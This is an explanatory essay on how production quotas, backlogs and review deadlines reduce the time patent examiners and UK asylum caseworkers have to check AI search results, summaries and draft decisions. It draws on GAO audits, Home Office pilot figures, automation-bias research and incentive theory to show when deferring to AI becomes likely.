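# Production Quotas and Time Pressure as Drivers of Examiner Deference to AI

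## Examiners, output targets and deference to AI

An examiner is an official who decides whether an application, claim, product or site meets a legal standard. Patent examiners, asylum and benefits adjudicators, drug reviewers and safety inspectors all do this work, most of them under some time limit. Some now also receive search results, summaries or draft text from AI. They can check this material or use it as it stands, but checking takes time, and output targets limit the time available for each case.

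### What an examiner does

When examining a patent application for a fishing lure, the examiner reads the description of the invention and works out what is covered by the claims, the sentences that define the patent's boundaries. The examiner then searches earlier patents and technical literature, known as prior art, for anything showing that the lure is not new or is an obvious step from what existed. The examiner allows or rejects the claims, with reasons, in a letter called an office action. If the examiner rejects the claims, the applicant can amend them, and the examiner reviews them again.

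GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, puts the average time for examining a patent application at 20 hours, of which the search can take about half. The time allowed varies with the technology and the examiner's seniority. One examiner might get 16.6 hours for an application on a fishing lure and 27.7 for one on satellite communication, while a junior colleague would get 30.2 hours for the same lure application. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024 and received about 527,000 new applications that year, or roughly 59 per examiner.

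Deciding an asylum claim in the United Kingdom requires a different kind of judgement. An official of the Home Office, the interior ministry, interviews the claimant, reads the transcript, compares the account with the ministry's notes on conditions in the country of origin, and writes a decision to grant or refuse protection. Interviews averaged about two hours in 2025, according to a Home Office figure in the borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more (Home Office, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025).

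In both jobs, managers can easily count finished decisions but have a much harder time judging how thorough each one was, because a rejection letter looks much the same after a two-hour search as after a ten-hour one.

### Where the time pressure comes from

**A production quota** is the amount of finished work an examiner must deliver in a period to earn a satisfactory rating. The agency's management sets it for each examiner individually. At the US patent office, the quota depends on the examiner's grade, the technology and the hours worked, and the office tallies completed steps in units called counts. Under the fiscal year 2026 rules in USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), an examiner who reaches 100 percent of the goal is "fully successful" and one below 90 percent is "unacceptable". Production is also a "critical element" of the job, and federal agencies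 may demote or remove an employee who fails even one critical element, as a US appeals court explains in an opinion on FindLaw.

Quality is also a critical element, with the same weight in the rating. But examiners told GAO that people lose their jobs over low output rather than poor quality, and that bonuses reward output and timeliness but not quality. GAO also cites 2014 testimony in which a former official described an office saying that no examiner was ever fired for poor work, as long as they produced plenty of it. Examiners in all six of GAO's focus groups described working unpaid hours to keep up, though GAO did not measure how common this is.

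British asylum officials also have personal targets. In *Asylum*, a ministerial written answer to Parliament, Norris (2025) describes targets that staff and their managers agree on, and rewards that depend on both output and quality. Tuckett found that 311 decision-makers were on performance management plans, the formal procedure for staff whose work falls short.

**A backlog** is an agency's stock of undecided cases, which grows whenever applications arrive faster than the agency decides them. Agency heads and ministers set goals for shrinking it. The US patent office's stock of unexamined applications rose from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to its annual report as published by AGA (2026), an association of government accountants. The office's director, Squires (2026), testified that it aimed to deal with the 80,000 oldest cases and keep the average total wait under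 28.1 months. In Britain, the Prime Minister promised in December 2022 to clear the older asylum cases within twelve months and triple the productivity of decision-makers, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspectorate's report on 2023.

An agency that misses such a goal faces embarrassment and expense more than any legal penalty. Hotels for asylum claimants were costing Britain over £6 million a day at the time of the 2023 inspection. When the Home Office missed its September 2025 deadline for getting its caseload below 50,000, it moved the deadline to December and met the goal in November. A backlog goal affects individual examiners only after managers turn it into a higher quota, a simpler procedure or more colleagues. The Home Office tried all of these. It doubled its caseworkers to 2,500 in a year, and a pilot of a new working method in Leeds raised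 output from 1.3 to 2.7 decisions per caseworker per week, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026).

**A fixed review deadline** is a date, set by law or policy, by which an agency must decide a case, however difficult it is. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed with drug companies to act on most standard new-drug applications within about ten months of accepting them. The companies' fees help pay for the reviews. A drug is not automatically approved if its review is late, but the FDA reports its record on meeting deadlines to Congress, which must renew the fee programme every five years. Missed deadlines could therefore harm the agency's funding as well as its reputation.

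British asylum claims have no deadline of this kind. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* notes that a caseworker should tell the claimant about the delay if six months pass without a decision, and that most legal challenges to delay fail.

An examiner can face a quota, deadlines and a backlog at the same time, but each creates pressure differently. Under a quota, an examiner can finish an easy case early and use the time saved on a hard one. A deadline applies to each case separately, so the pressure should be greatest when a case is difficult or when several are due together. Pressure from a backlog doesn't rise and fall in this way, and it can last for years.

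### Four kinds of AI output and what it takes to check them

An independent check means testing an AI output against the underlying file, evidence, or the examiner's own search. The method depends on what the AI has produced.

Since September 2022, US patent examiners have had a tool called Similarity Search. The USPTO says it turns the text of an application into a query and returns a ranked list of similar documents. Examiners can ignore the list. A newer programme runs an automated search before examination begins and sends the applicant up to ten ranked documents, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

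An examiner can quickly check the documents on such a list by opening each one and seeing whether it discloses what the claim covers. Finding documents the list left out requires searching with different keywords or in different collections, which is the work the tool was supposed to shorten. On GAO's figures, a full search takes about ten of the average twenty hours. Repeating all of it saves no time, while running two or three extra queries tells the examiner something about the list but cannot establish that it is complete. Even before this checking, an AI search does not always save time. Examiners have said in USPTO surveys that the available AI tools prolong examination and are not yet useful.

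The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts. In its 2024 pilots, officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Specialists read every summary before the officials did and withdrew 9 percent for inaccuracies or missing information.

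An examiner has to read the transcript to check a summary. Page references would make each statement quicker to verify, but the pilot version had none, and some officials said they saved little time for that reason. Even with references, an examiner could find a fact the summary omits only by reading the transcript. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, gives the ministry's rule that the summary is an aid and that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. If they do, the 23 minutes saved must come from getting back into a case faster, and some users did describe the summary as a refresher. Officials could also save that time by reading less of the transcript, and the times they log themselves can't be used to tell which happened.

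A *risk score* is a number or grade for how likely a case is to involve fraud, error or danger. Suppose a benefits adjudicator opens a housing support claim and sees a high fraud score. The score alone contains no statement that the adjudicator could verify. To check it independently, the adjudicator has to go through the payslips, tenancy agreement and bank statements and ask whether they would look suspicious without the score. Low scores are even harder to check, because usually nobody looks closely at those cases. An agency can find out what its scores miss only by fully examining some low-scoring cases anyway.

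*A draft decision.* Here the AI proposes the outcome and the reasons, and the examiner edits and signs. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* describes planned tools for patent examiners that would match each claim to passages in earlier documents, with exact citations, and draft the argument that an invention is obvious. Exact citations speed up part of the check, but the examiner must still judge whether the argument holds and whether the file would support the opposite result. A draft based on an incomplete search also omits whatever the search missed.

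### Deference, overreliance and justified reliance

Deference means accepting an AI output as the basis of a decision without an independent check. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Either can occur without the other, because deference concerns how the examiner worked and overreliance concerns the result. An examiner may defer to a correct summary and do no harm, or may check a wrong summary carefully, miss the mistake and follow it anyway.

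Some deference is sensible. Imagine a tool that gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100. An examiner who signs all 100 gets 95 right, with an overreliance rate of 100 percent, having accepted all five wrong outputs. A colleague who spends an hour checking each one and catches four of the five errors gets 99 right, at a price of 25 hours per error caught. For a minor patent that may be too much. For a decision that could return someone to persecution, it probably is not. In general a check is worth making when

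*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the loss from the error and *c* the cost of checking. Reliance is justified when the inequality fails and the examiner has good grounds for the estimate of *p*. The difficulty for examination is that different people bear the two sides. The applicant or the public suffers most of *L*, while an examiner on a quota pays *c* out of his or her own rating.

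Research on AI advice uses similar terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. It uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that an observer cannot infer reliance when a person's first judgement already matches the AI's. Experimenters therefore often record an answer before showing the advice and count how many people switch, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". If an examiner opens the AI summary first, there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one.

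### Automation bias

Research on these habits began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with the US space agency NASA, studied how pilots and students used automated aids. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses that term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These are either omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, or commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without verifying it or despite evidence against it.

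A patent examiner makes an omission error by overlooking an earlier patent that is missing from the ranked list. An asylum official makes a commission error by relying on a wrong date in the summary when the transcript has the correct one. Commission errors are easier to detect afterwards because the wrong statement is in the file, whereas detecting an omission error requires finding what was missed.

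Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students worked on a flight simulator, half of them with an aid they knew to be imperfect. On six events that the aid failed to flag, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six false instructions, although accurate gauges on the same screen contradicted the instructions. Yet they did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. An aid can raise average performance while producing new errors, which is one reason an agency's overall accuracy figures may not reveal automation bias.

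Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This finding is relevant to examiners with full dockets, but it comes from other settings. In Skitka's simulator, students could verify the automation by glancing at a gauge, and they had no quota or legal responsibility for the result.

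Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "overreliance" suggests a fault in the user's attitude, which makes more training seem the natural cure, although the errors have several causes and training does not address them all. If an examiner skips a check because the quota leaves no time for it, a course on the limits of AI will not give the examiner more time.

### Two open questions

Time pressure may make examiners more likely to defer to AI, and agencies that adopt AI may then remove the time for checking it. The second possibility would be a case of what economists call the ratchet effect, in which a manager sees good performance and raises the target, so that time saved in one period becomes required output in the next. Agencies present AI as a way to get through more work. Norris (2026) told Parliament that the Home Office was investing in AI to explore how it could improve productivity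 and speed up asylum cases, and USPTO's *Head of the class* credits the full adoption of AI tools in its trademark division with "increased throughput". Neither statement shows that an agency raised a target because of AI.

Few field studies observe quotas, AI and examiner behaviour together, but there is direct evidence on parts of the problem. In most of GAO's focus groups, patent examiners said they often do not have time to complete a thorough search, though this testimony concerns quotas, not AI. The Home Office's pilots observed examiners using AI, and none of the 11 officials interviewed about the summaries felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. But the sample was small, the officials were describing their own conduct, and the pilots did not compare officials under tighter and looser targets.

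## How a target sets the time left for checking

When an agency sets a production quota, it also indirectly sets how much time an examiner has for independent checks. Even if an AI tool saves more than an hour on every case, the quota can leave the examiner no time to check any of the tool's output.

### From the quota to minutes per case

Dividing the time available by the cases required gives the minutes for each case. Some of those minutes go on unavoidable work, the steps without which no decision can go out. Checking time is what remains:

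*checking time = (minutes available ÷ cases required) − unavoidable minutes per case*

In a hypothetical example, an asylum official works 35 hours a week and must decide 14 claims, which allows 150 minutes for each. Reading the file takes 90 minutes and writing the decision takes 60. This leaves no time for checking, but the official has read the evidence directly, so there is no AI output to check.

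The agency then introduces an AI summary that takes 20 minutes to read. This cuts the unavoidable work to 80 minutes per case and leaves 70 minutes for checking. Properly checking the summary against the file takes 50 minutes, which brings the total to 130 minutes per case. At a target of 14 cases, that leaves 20 minutes to spare on each.

Managers might instead treat all 70 minutes as a saving. Dividing 2,100 by 80 gives a quota of 26, which leaves 46 seconds per case for checking. If they count the check as part of the job, they divide by 130 and get 16. Before rounding to whole cases, the real gain from the tool is about 15 percent, compared with an apparent gain of nearly 90 percent.

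| Weekly quota | Minutes per case | Checking time per case | Cases the official can check fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 150 | 70 | 14 |
| 16 | 131 | 51 | 16 |
| 17 | 124 | 44 | 14 |
| 20 | 105 | 25 | 10 |
| 23 | 91 | 11 | 5 |
| 26 | 81 | 1 | 0 |

At quotas between 16 and 26 decisions a week, the official has to ration checking time. At a quota of 20, he or she could check ten summaries properly and defer to the other ten, or skim the file for 25 minutes in every case. Each extra decision takes 80 minutes, enough time for 1.6 full checks, so raising the quota from 16 to 20 adds four decisions a week and removes six full checks.

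The example assumes that the check takes much less time than the reading it replaces. But the official may have to read the whole file, either to catch omissions or to follow the Home Office's rule. If the summary does not speed up that reading, the check takes 90 minutes and each case takes 170. The official can then decide only 12 claims a week, two fewer than before the tool.

A higher quota also removes the option of ignoring the tool. The old method took 150 minutes, so at any quota above 14 the official can't use it for every claim. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) mathematically models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. When the worker's time is capped, some workers who would have done the task by hand switch to unchecked AI, because manual work no longer fits the cap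 and they are too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. In this example the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent, so the switch lowers quality. The result is theoretical and the researchers chose the parameters, but workers in the model defer to the AI without being biased or lazy.

### When a check pays the examiner

An examiner who has time for a check may still not make it. From the examiner's own point of view, a check is worth making when

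*p × d × r × F > m × v*

As before, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong and *d* the chance that a check finds the error. The new terms are *r*, the chance that someone traces a missed error to the examiner; *F*, the penalty if they do; *m*, the minutes the check takes; and *v*, the value of a minute towards the quota.

Figures from the US patent office give a rough idea of *r* and *F*. GAO found that supervisors there must review at least eight of an examiner's office actions a year. The average examiner issues about 140. A supervisor who reviews only the minimum, chosen at random, would therefore catch about 6 percent of an examiner's errors even if they spotted every error in the actions they reviewed. The real chance of being caught may be lower, since supervisors need not choose at random. One examiner told GAO that the supervisor let examiners pick which actions to submit. A supervisor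 who finds an error can also treat it as a coaching matter and leave it out of the examiner's rating.

The penalty for errors is also weak. To calculate an examiner's error rate, the office divides the number of letters with recorded errors by the number the examiner issued, including those nobody reviewed. An examiner with a clear error in all eight reviewed letters has an error rate of 5.7 percent, which is under the 6.49 percent limit for a "fully successful" rating. Errors can still keep an examiner from getting a higher rating, although 84 percent of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings in fiscal year 2023. These rules apply to senior examiners; a senior colleague reviews all of a junior examiner's work before it goes out.

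Suppose one AI summary in ten contains a serious error, a 50-minute check finds 80 percent of such errors, and *r* is 6 percent. The check is worth the examiner's time only if the penalty for being caught exceeds about 10,400 minutes of quota time, or five working weeks. If the tool improves until only one summary in a hundred contains a serious error, that threshold rises to fifty weeks.

For the public, the calculation uses the whole harm of the error (*L* in the earlier rule) instead of *r × F*, because a wrongly refused refugee suffers whether or not anyone learns whose mistake it was. On the same assumptions, the check is worth making if the harm exceeds the value of about ten hours of an official's time, or three weeks with the better tool. In patents the harm includes higher prices, litigation and weaker incentives to invent. Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights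 for Innovation*, estimated the net social cost of imperfect screening at roughly $25 billion for each year's US applications.

A tighter quota and a more accurate tool change different parts of the rule:

| Term | Tighter quota | More accurate tool |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the output is wrong | No change | Falls |
| *d*, chance the check finds the error | Falls if the examiner hurries | May fall |
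| *r*, chance someone traces the error | Falls if the number of reviews stays fixed | No change |
| *F*, penalty | No change | No change |
| *m*, minutes needed | No change | Little change |
| *v*, value of a minute | Rises | No change |

The value of a minute rises unevenly. At 14 cases, the official has time left over after checking, and bonuses aside, that time does not help meet the quota. Above 16, a 50-minute check takes more than half the time needed to finish another case. A minute matters a great deal to an examiner close to the minimum, because the next case may decide whether the job is safe.

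The effect on *r* is easier to overlook. If patent examiners' output rose in the same proportion as the quota in the example, from 14 to 26, the average examiner would issue 260 office actions a year. Eight reviews would then cover 3 percent of them instead of 6. Eight faulty letters would also produce a lower error rate, 3.1 percent, so the examiner's quality score would improve even though the work had not.

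With a more accurate tool, *p* falls, and some checks stop being worthwhile for the public as well as for the examiner. But the remaining errors may be harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so verifying a very accurate tool can take more effort. The time needed hardly changes, because an examiner has to go through a summary to learn that it is correct. Better design could shorten the check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research from outside government in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

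Using accuracy bonuses to keep examiners checking becomes steadily more expensive as the AI improves, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for each correct output. The worker's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so the expected return on effort is proportional to the probability of an AI error, *p*, times the bonus. If *p* drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, the bonus must rise tenfold to produce the same effort. More elaborate schemes, such as random spot checks or bonuses for overall accuracy, have the same problem. Yin and colleagues showed that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the amount needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

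They were extending work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who concluded that a rational organisation might prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Both models describe workers who respond to pay. Examiners on a government salary differ from those workers in many ways, so the direction of the result is more likely to apply to them than the exact rate.

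Workers' behaviour can also change abruptly. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing the whole task by hand to accepting the AI's output unchecked. Raising the AI's success rate by five percentage points made results worse for some workers, mainly those who were quick at the task but weak at spotting the AI's errors.

### Rewarding what managers can count

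The patent office gives equal weight to output and quality, but this may not solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied employees who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Its critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

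In the simplest version of their theory, the worker divides a day between two duties. Here these can be finishing cases, which the employer can count, and checking, which it can't. The strain on the worker depends only on the total work done, and up to a point people don't mind working. On a fixed wage, the worker gains nothing by favouring either duty, so is willing to split the day as the employer asks. If the employer adds a payment for each finished case, moving an hour from checking to casework takes no extra effort and earns the worker money, so the worker moves every hour. If the unmeasured duty is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for output.

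Real duties are rarely such perfect substitutes. In a more general version the worker does some of the unmeasured duty anyway, and the best reward for measured output rises and falls with

*B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)*

*B₁* and *B₂* are the benefits to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured duties. *C₁₂* is how much effort on one duty makes effort on the other harder for the worker, and *C₂₂* is how quickly the unmeasured duty becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. When the duties compete for the same hours, *C₁₂* is positive and the employer should reward output less. When one duty makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and a stronger reward for output does less damage.

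An AI summary may change the sign of that term. Without the summary, an asylum official has to read the file to write the decision, so careful reading helps to finish the case. Once the summary supplies enough to write from, further reading mostly delays the next case. If so, the agency should weaken its reward for output when it introduces the tool, rather than strengthen it by raising the quota. This inference comes from a theory about contractors, sales staff and teachers, and nobody appears to have tested it on examiners.

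A quota also differs from the steady piece rate in the theory because an examiner gains a lot by reaching the required number but, apart from bonuses, little by exceeding it. The incentive to check less should therefore be strongest among examiners who are struggling to keep up.

Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, which makes output pay less harmful. The patent office's equal weighting would have the same effect if its quality score responded to careful work. But an examiner can pass with errors in every reviewed letter, so the score responds very little. The office adopted the equal weighting in fiscal year 2021 and, according to GAO, has not assessed whether it made examination more thorough.

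### Professional pride, slack and unpaid hours

So far the examiner checks only to avoid a penalty, which is too cynical a picture of at least one agency. Matcham and Schankerman modelled the negotiation between patent applicants and examiners using data on 55 million decisions from 2010 to 2015. They included a personal cost that examiners feel when they grant more than they think an applicant deserves. When the researchers removed that cost in a simulation, examiners granted invalid patents four times as often. Changing the examiners' external rewards made almost no difference to the social cost of screening. Removing the credit system also had a much smaller effect than removing the motivation, according to the page for a podcast by Phillips and Schankerman (2026), *How well does patent screening work?*

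Pride adds a term to the decision rule:

*p × d × (r × F + G) > m × v*

*G* is how much the examiner minds having made the mistake. It is not multiplied by *r* because a conscientious examiner minds even an error that nobody traces. If, as before, one summary in ten is wrong and a check finds 80 percent of errors, an examiner who would give up about ten and a half hours of quota time to avoid a serious mistake has enough reason to check, even with no penalty.

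This is the best evidence against a purely mercenary model, and it comes from real examiners. But the data predate current AI tools, and the motivation in the study is a dislike of granting claims that examiners believe are invalid. An examiner who accepted an AI search result without checking it has no such belief, so pride may protect less well against unnoticed errors. The Wharton article argues that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, though it relies on contract theory rather than observations of examiners. Pride also doesn't give examiners more time. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that even motivated reviewers have limited capacity, and at a quota of 26 even the most dedicated official has only 46 seconds for a check that takes 50 minutes.

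Some examiners have more time for checking than the formula predicts, because they finish the unavoidable work faster than the agency estimates. An official who needs 60 minutes where the agency allows 80 still has about 20 minutes for checking at a quota of 26. IPWatchdog's *Commerce IG Report* (2016) covers an investigation by the US Commerce Department's inspector general into hours that patent examiners claimed but that the records did not support. One group had 42,384 such hours and still earned production bonuses. The inspector general concluded that these examiners appeared to have met or beaten their goals in less time than the office allowed.

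So some quotas contained slack, at least before the office increased examination time in 2019. But examiners do not necessarily use spare time for checking, and the investigators' concern in this case was that these examiners had not been working at all. The amount of slack also varies among examiners. In GAO's 2016 survey, as FEDweek reported, an estimated 70 percent said they did not have enough time for a thorough examination with a typical workload. Examiners can ask for more time on a hard case, but those in GAO's later focus groups said it was difficult to get. One said the usual allowance was one or two hours, and another called asking for it "a cardinal sin" in his or her unit.

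Many examiners make up the shortfall in their own time. GAO reported in 2007 that 70 percent of patent examiners had worked unpaid overtime in the previous year to meet their production goals, and about the same share reported voluntary or uncompensated overtime in the 2016 survey. These figures are direct evidence about quotas, though not about AI. In the asylum example, an official with a quota of 17 could check every summary by working just under two unpaid hours a week. A quota of 20 would require more than eight hours, and a quota of 26 more than 21, which few people could keep up for long.

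Patent examiners told GAO that some colleagues use a less visible method, taking paid leave and working through it. The office lowers an examiner's output goal for time spent on leave. If the asylum official had a quota of 20 and the same rule applied, taking one day's leave each week would cut the quota to 16. By working that day anyway, the official would have 131 minutes per case, just enough for the 130-minute job with a full check. The agency would record 16 decisions in 28 hours, or 105 minutes each, and managers relying on those records would conclude that a quota of 20 leaves enough time for checking.

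## The patent count system and what less time does to examination

The US patent office publishes enough of its rules for readers to repeat the asylum official's calculation with real figures. Examiners also get less time for the same kind of case when they are promoted, so researchers have been able to study how less time affects the same examiner's decisions. This evidence comes directly from examiners working to quotas, but nearly all of it concerns examination without AI.

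### From counts to hours

A standard application is worth two counts. According to GAO, the first office action earns 1.25 of them, and each later step, such as a second office action after the applicant replies, earns up to 0.5. That leaves 0.75 counts for everything after the first action.

The hours behind those two counts depend on the technology and on the examiner's grade. Expectancy is the number of hours the office allots to an application in a given technology, and USPTO puts the range at about 19 to 35. The office then divides expectancy by a position factor, which rises with the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale (GS, for General Schedule):

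*hours allowed = expectancy ÷ position factor*

In GAO's fishing-lure example, the 16.6 hours match the standard grade, GS-12, where the position factor is 1. Dividing 16.6 by the junior examiner's factor of 0.55 gives the 30.2 hours that GAO quotes. Dividing it by the GS-14 factor of 1.35 gives 12.3 hours for an examiner who can sign decisions without a colleague's approval.

| Grade | Position factor | Hours for the lure application | Hours for search, at 40 to 50 percent |
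|---|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | 0.55 | 30.2 | 12.1–15.1 |
| GS-7 | 0.70 | 23.7 | 9.5–11.9 |
| GS-9 | 0.80 | 20.8 | 8.3–10.4 |
| GS-11 | 0.90 | 18.4 | 7.4–9.2 |
| GS-12 | 1.00 | 16.6 | 6.6–8.3 |
| GS-13 | 1.15 | 14.4 | 5.8–7.2 |
| GS-14 | 1.35 | 12.3 | 4.9–6.1 |

The figure for lures is slightly below the lowest expectancy in the office's October 2025 slides. With an expectancy of 19 hours, the most junior examiner would get 34.5 hours and a GS-14 examiner would get 14.1.

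To rate an examiner's output, the office converts completed steps back into hours and compares them with the time spent examining:

*production percentage = hours earned ÷ hours spent examining × 100*

A GS-14 examiner on lure applications earns about 6.1 hours of credit per count. A first action is worth 1.25 counts, so it earns 7.7 hours of credit, however long it took. In the USPTO's example, an examiner earns 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work, or 105 percent, which the office rates "commendable".

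Holidays, leave and training do not count as examining hours. In fiscal year 2025, examination took up about 77 percent of the standard 80-hour fortnight, or roughly 62 hours. To meet 100 percent of the production quota in that time, a GS-14 examiner who handled only lure applications would have to complete the equivalent of five, and a GS-5 recruit the equivalent of two.

### What fits into twelve hours

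The GS-14 examiner has five or six hours to search for anything that shows the lure is old or obvious. The material to search includes more than 12 million US patents, up from just under 9 million at the start of 2015, as well as foreign patents and technical literature. The other six or seven hours have to cover reading the application, comparing it with the search results, writing the office actions and handling the applicant's replies. Many cases also involve an interview with the applicant's side. The USPTO counts about six interviews for every ten applications that end in a grant, an abandonment or a refiling.

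An experienced examiner should need less time than a recruit, especially in a familiar field, but examiners often get applications in unfamiliar ones. In GAO's 2016 survey, an estimated 42 percent of examiners said they always or often received subject matter whose prior art they knew from their education or earlier work. Examiners in some of the 2025 focus groups described applications that combined more technologies than any one examiner would know.

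Examiners have even less time for the second round. Some told GAO that applicants sometimes file broad claims, wait for the first rejection, and then rewrite the claims so heavily that the result is essentially a new application. One said that examiners get four hours for a final rejection, which is too little to re-examine a new set of claims. That fits the lure example, in which half a count is worth 4.2 hours at the standard grade and 3.1 hours at GS-14. If the new claims need as much work as the originals, for which a GS-14 examiner earned 7.7 hours, that examiner is 4.6 hours short.

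Some examiners believe applicants do this to force the office to grant the patent. Officials gave GAO a more innocent explanation, that applicants may not know when they file whether an invention has commercial value and only later invest in careful claims. The examiner has the same shortfall whichever explanation is right.

The office adds a little time for some kinds of extra work. Under the 2026 rules, for example, an examiner gets an additional hour when an applicant submits 50 or more references, which works out to at most 72 seconds per reference.

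### What examiners told GAO

GAO held six focus groups, arranged by experience and technology, with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. Examiners in all six said they try to meet the quality standard in the time they have. But examiners in most groups described unfinished searches, and some groups included examiners who thought they could probably find more relevant documents with more time.

One examiner said "[Output] is the name of the game" and thought quality should be "good enough" and output as high as possible. Examiners risked dismissal for low output and received no bonuses for quality, which also pushed them to put output first.

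Examiners stand to benefit from easier targets, and a sample of fifty is too small to show how often searches stop too early. But examiners made similar complaints in the office's own surveys, which go to a representative sample of more than 700 of them. In late 2023, respondents said that managers cared more about output than quality and that examiners needed more time because the amount of prior art kept growing.

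The office replied that extra time brings diminishing returns. It had assessed examination time after GAO recommended this in 2016, and officials said surveys suggested that applicants were satisfied with both speed and quality. But extra time can be worth giving even if its returns diminish, and applicants are poor judges of whether the office grants patents too easily, because a wrongly granted patent benefits its owner and harms others.

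The office increased examination time by an average of about 9 percent in 2019, or roughly an hour for an application that previously got twelve. It told GAO that the number of office actions failing the legal requirements then fell by 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023. But GAO found that the office had set no quality goals for the extra time and had not rigorously evaluated its effect. The office also changed examiners' performance appraisals in 2021, so comparing fiscal years 2020 and 2023 doesn't show how much of the drop came from the extra time.

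USPTO also presents AI search as a way to offset time constraints. By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with AI search features. GAO found that USPTO counted how often examiners used the tools but had not assessed whether the tools helped them find more appropriate prior art.

### Less time for the same examiner

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion. Each promotion reduces an examiner's allotted hours by about 10 to 15 percent, so someone who rises from GS-7 to GS-14 has about half as much time for the same kind of application. Under the schedule in force at the time, the allotment for inventions in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, fell from 45.1 hours to 23.4 between those grades.

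In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), they followed examiners through these promotions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and used freedom-of-information requests to get the grades and start dates of about 9,000 examiners. In simplified form, their model was

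*chance of a grant = examiner + year + grade + experience*

Each term adds to or subtracts from the chance that an application succeeds. The examiner term accounts for lasting differences between examiners, such as how lenient they are, so the grade term captures how the same examiner's decisions change after promotion. Some versions of the model left out the experience term, and others added features of the application.

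The comparison is valid only if senior examiners don't receive better applications than junior ones. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, and Frakes and Wasserman found that the share of applications previously filed in Europe or Japan did not change meaningfully with examiner grade. The share from large companies also barely changed from GS-11 upwards.

| Outcome | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points | Same change, with experience in the model |
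|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | not given | −7.0 |

Grant rates rose with every promotion, and a decline in obviousness rejections helps explain why. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding a single earlier document that covers it, but rejecting it as obvious usually requires finding several documents that each cover part of it and explaining why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness rejections therefore take longer, and they declined more consistently than any other kind as examiners' time shrank.

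The evidence on searching is weaker. Frakes and Wasserman couldn't observe searches directly, so they used the share of documents cited in each granted patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. They call this measure crude, and the share falls by only two points once the model includes experience.

To judge the quality of the additional patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Suppose an examiner grants 60 patents, of which 30 also succeed abroad. After a promotion, the examiner grants 80 from a similar pool, and 36 succeed abroad. The success rate has fallen only from 50 to 45 percent, but just 6 of the additional 20 patents succeeded. A modest fall in the average can therefore mean that the additional patents are much weaker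 than the rest. Frakes and Wasserman add that a weaker patent is not necessarily invalid.

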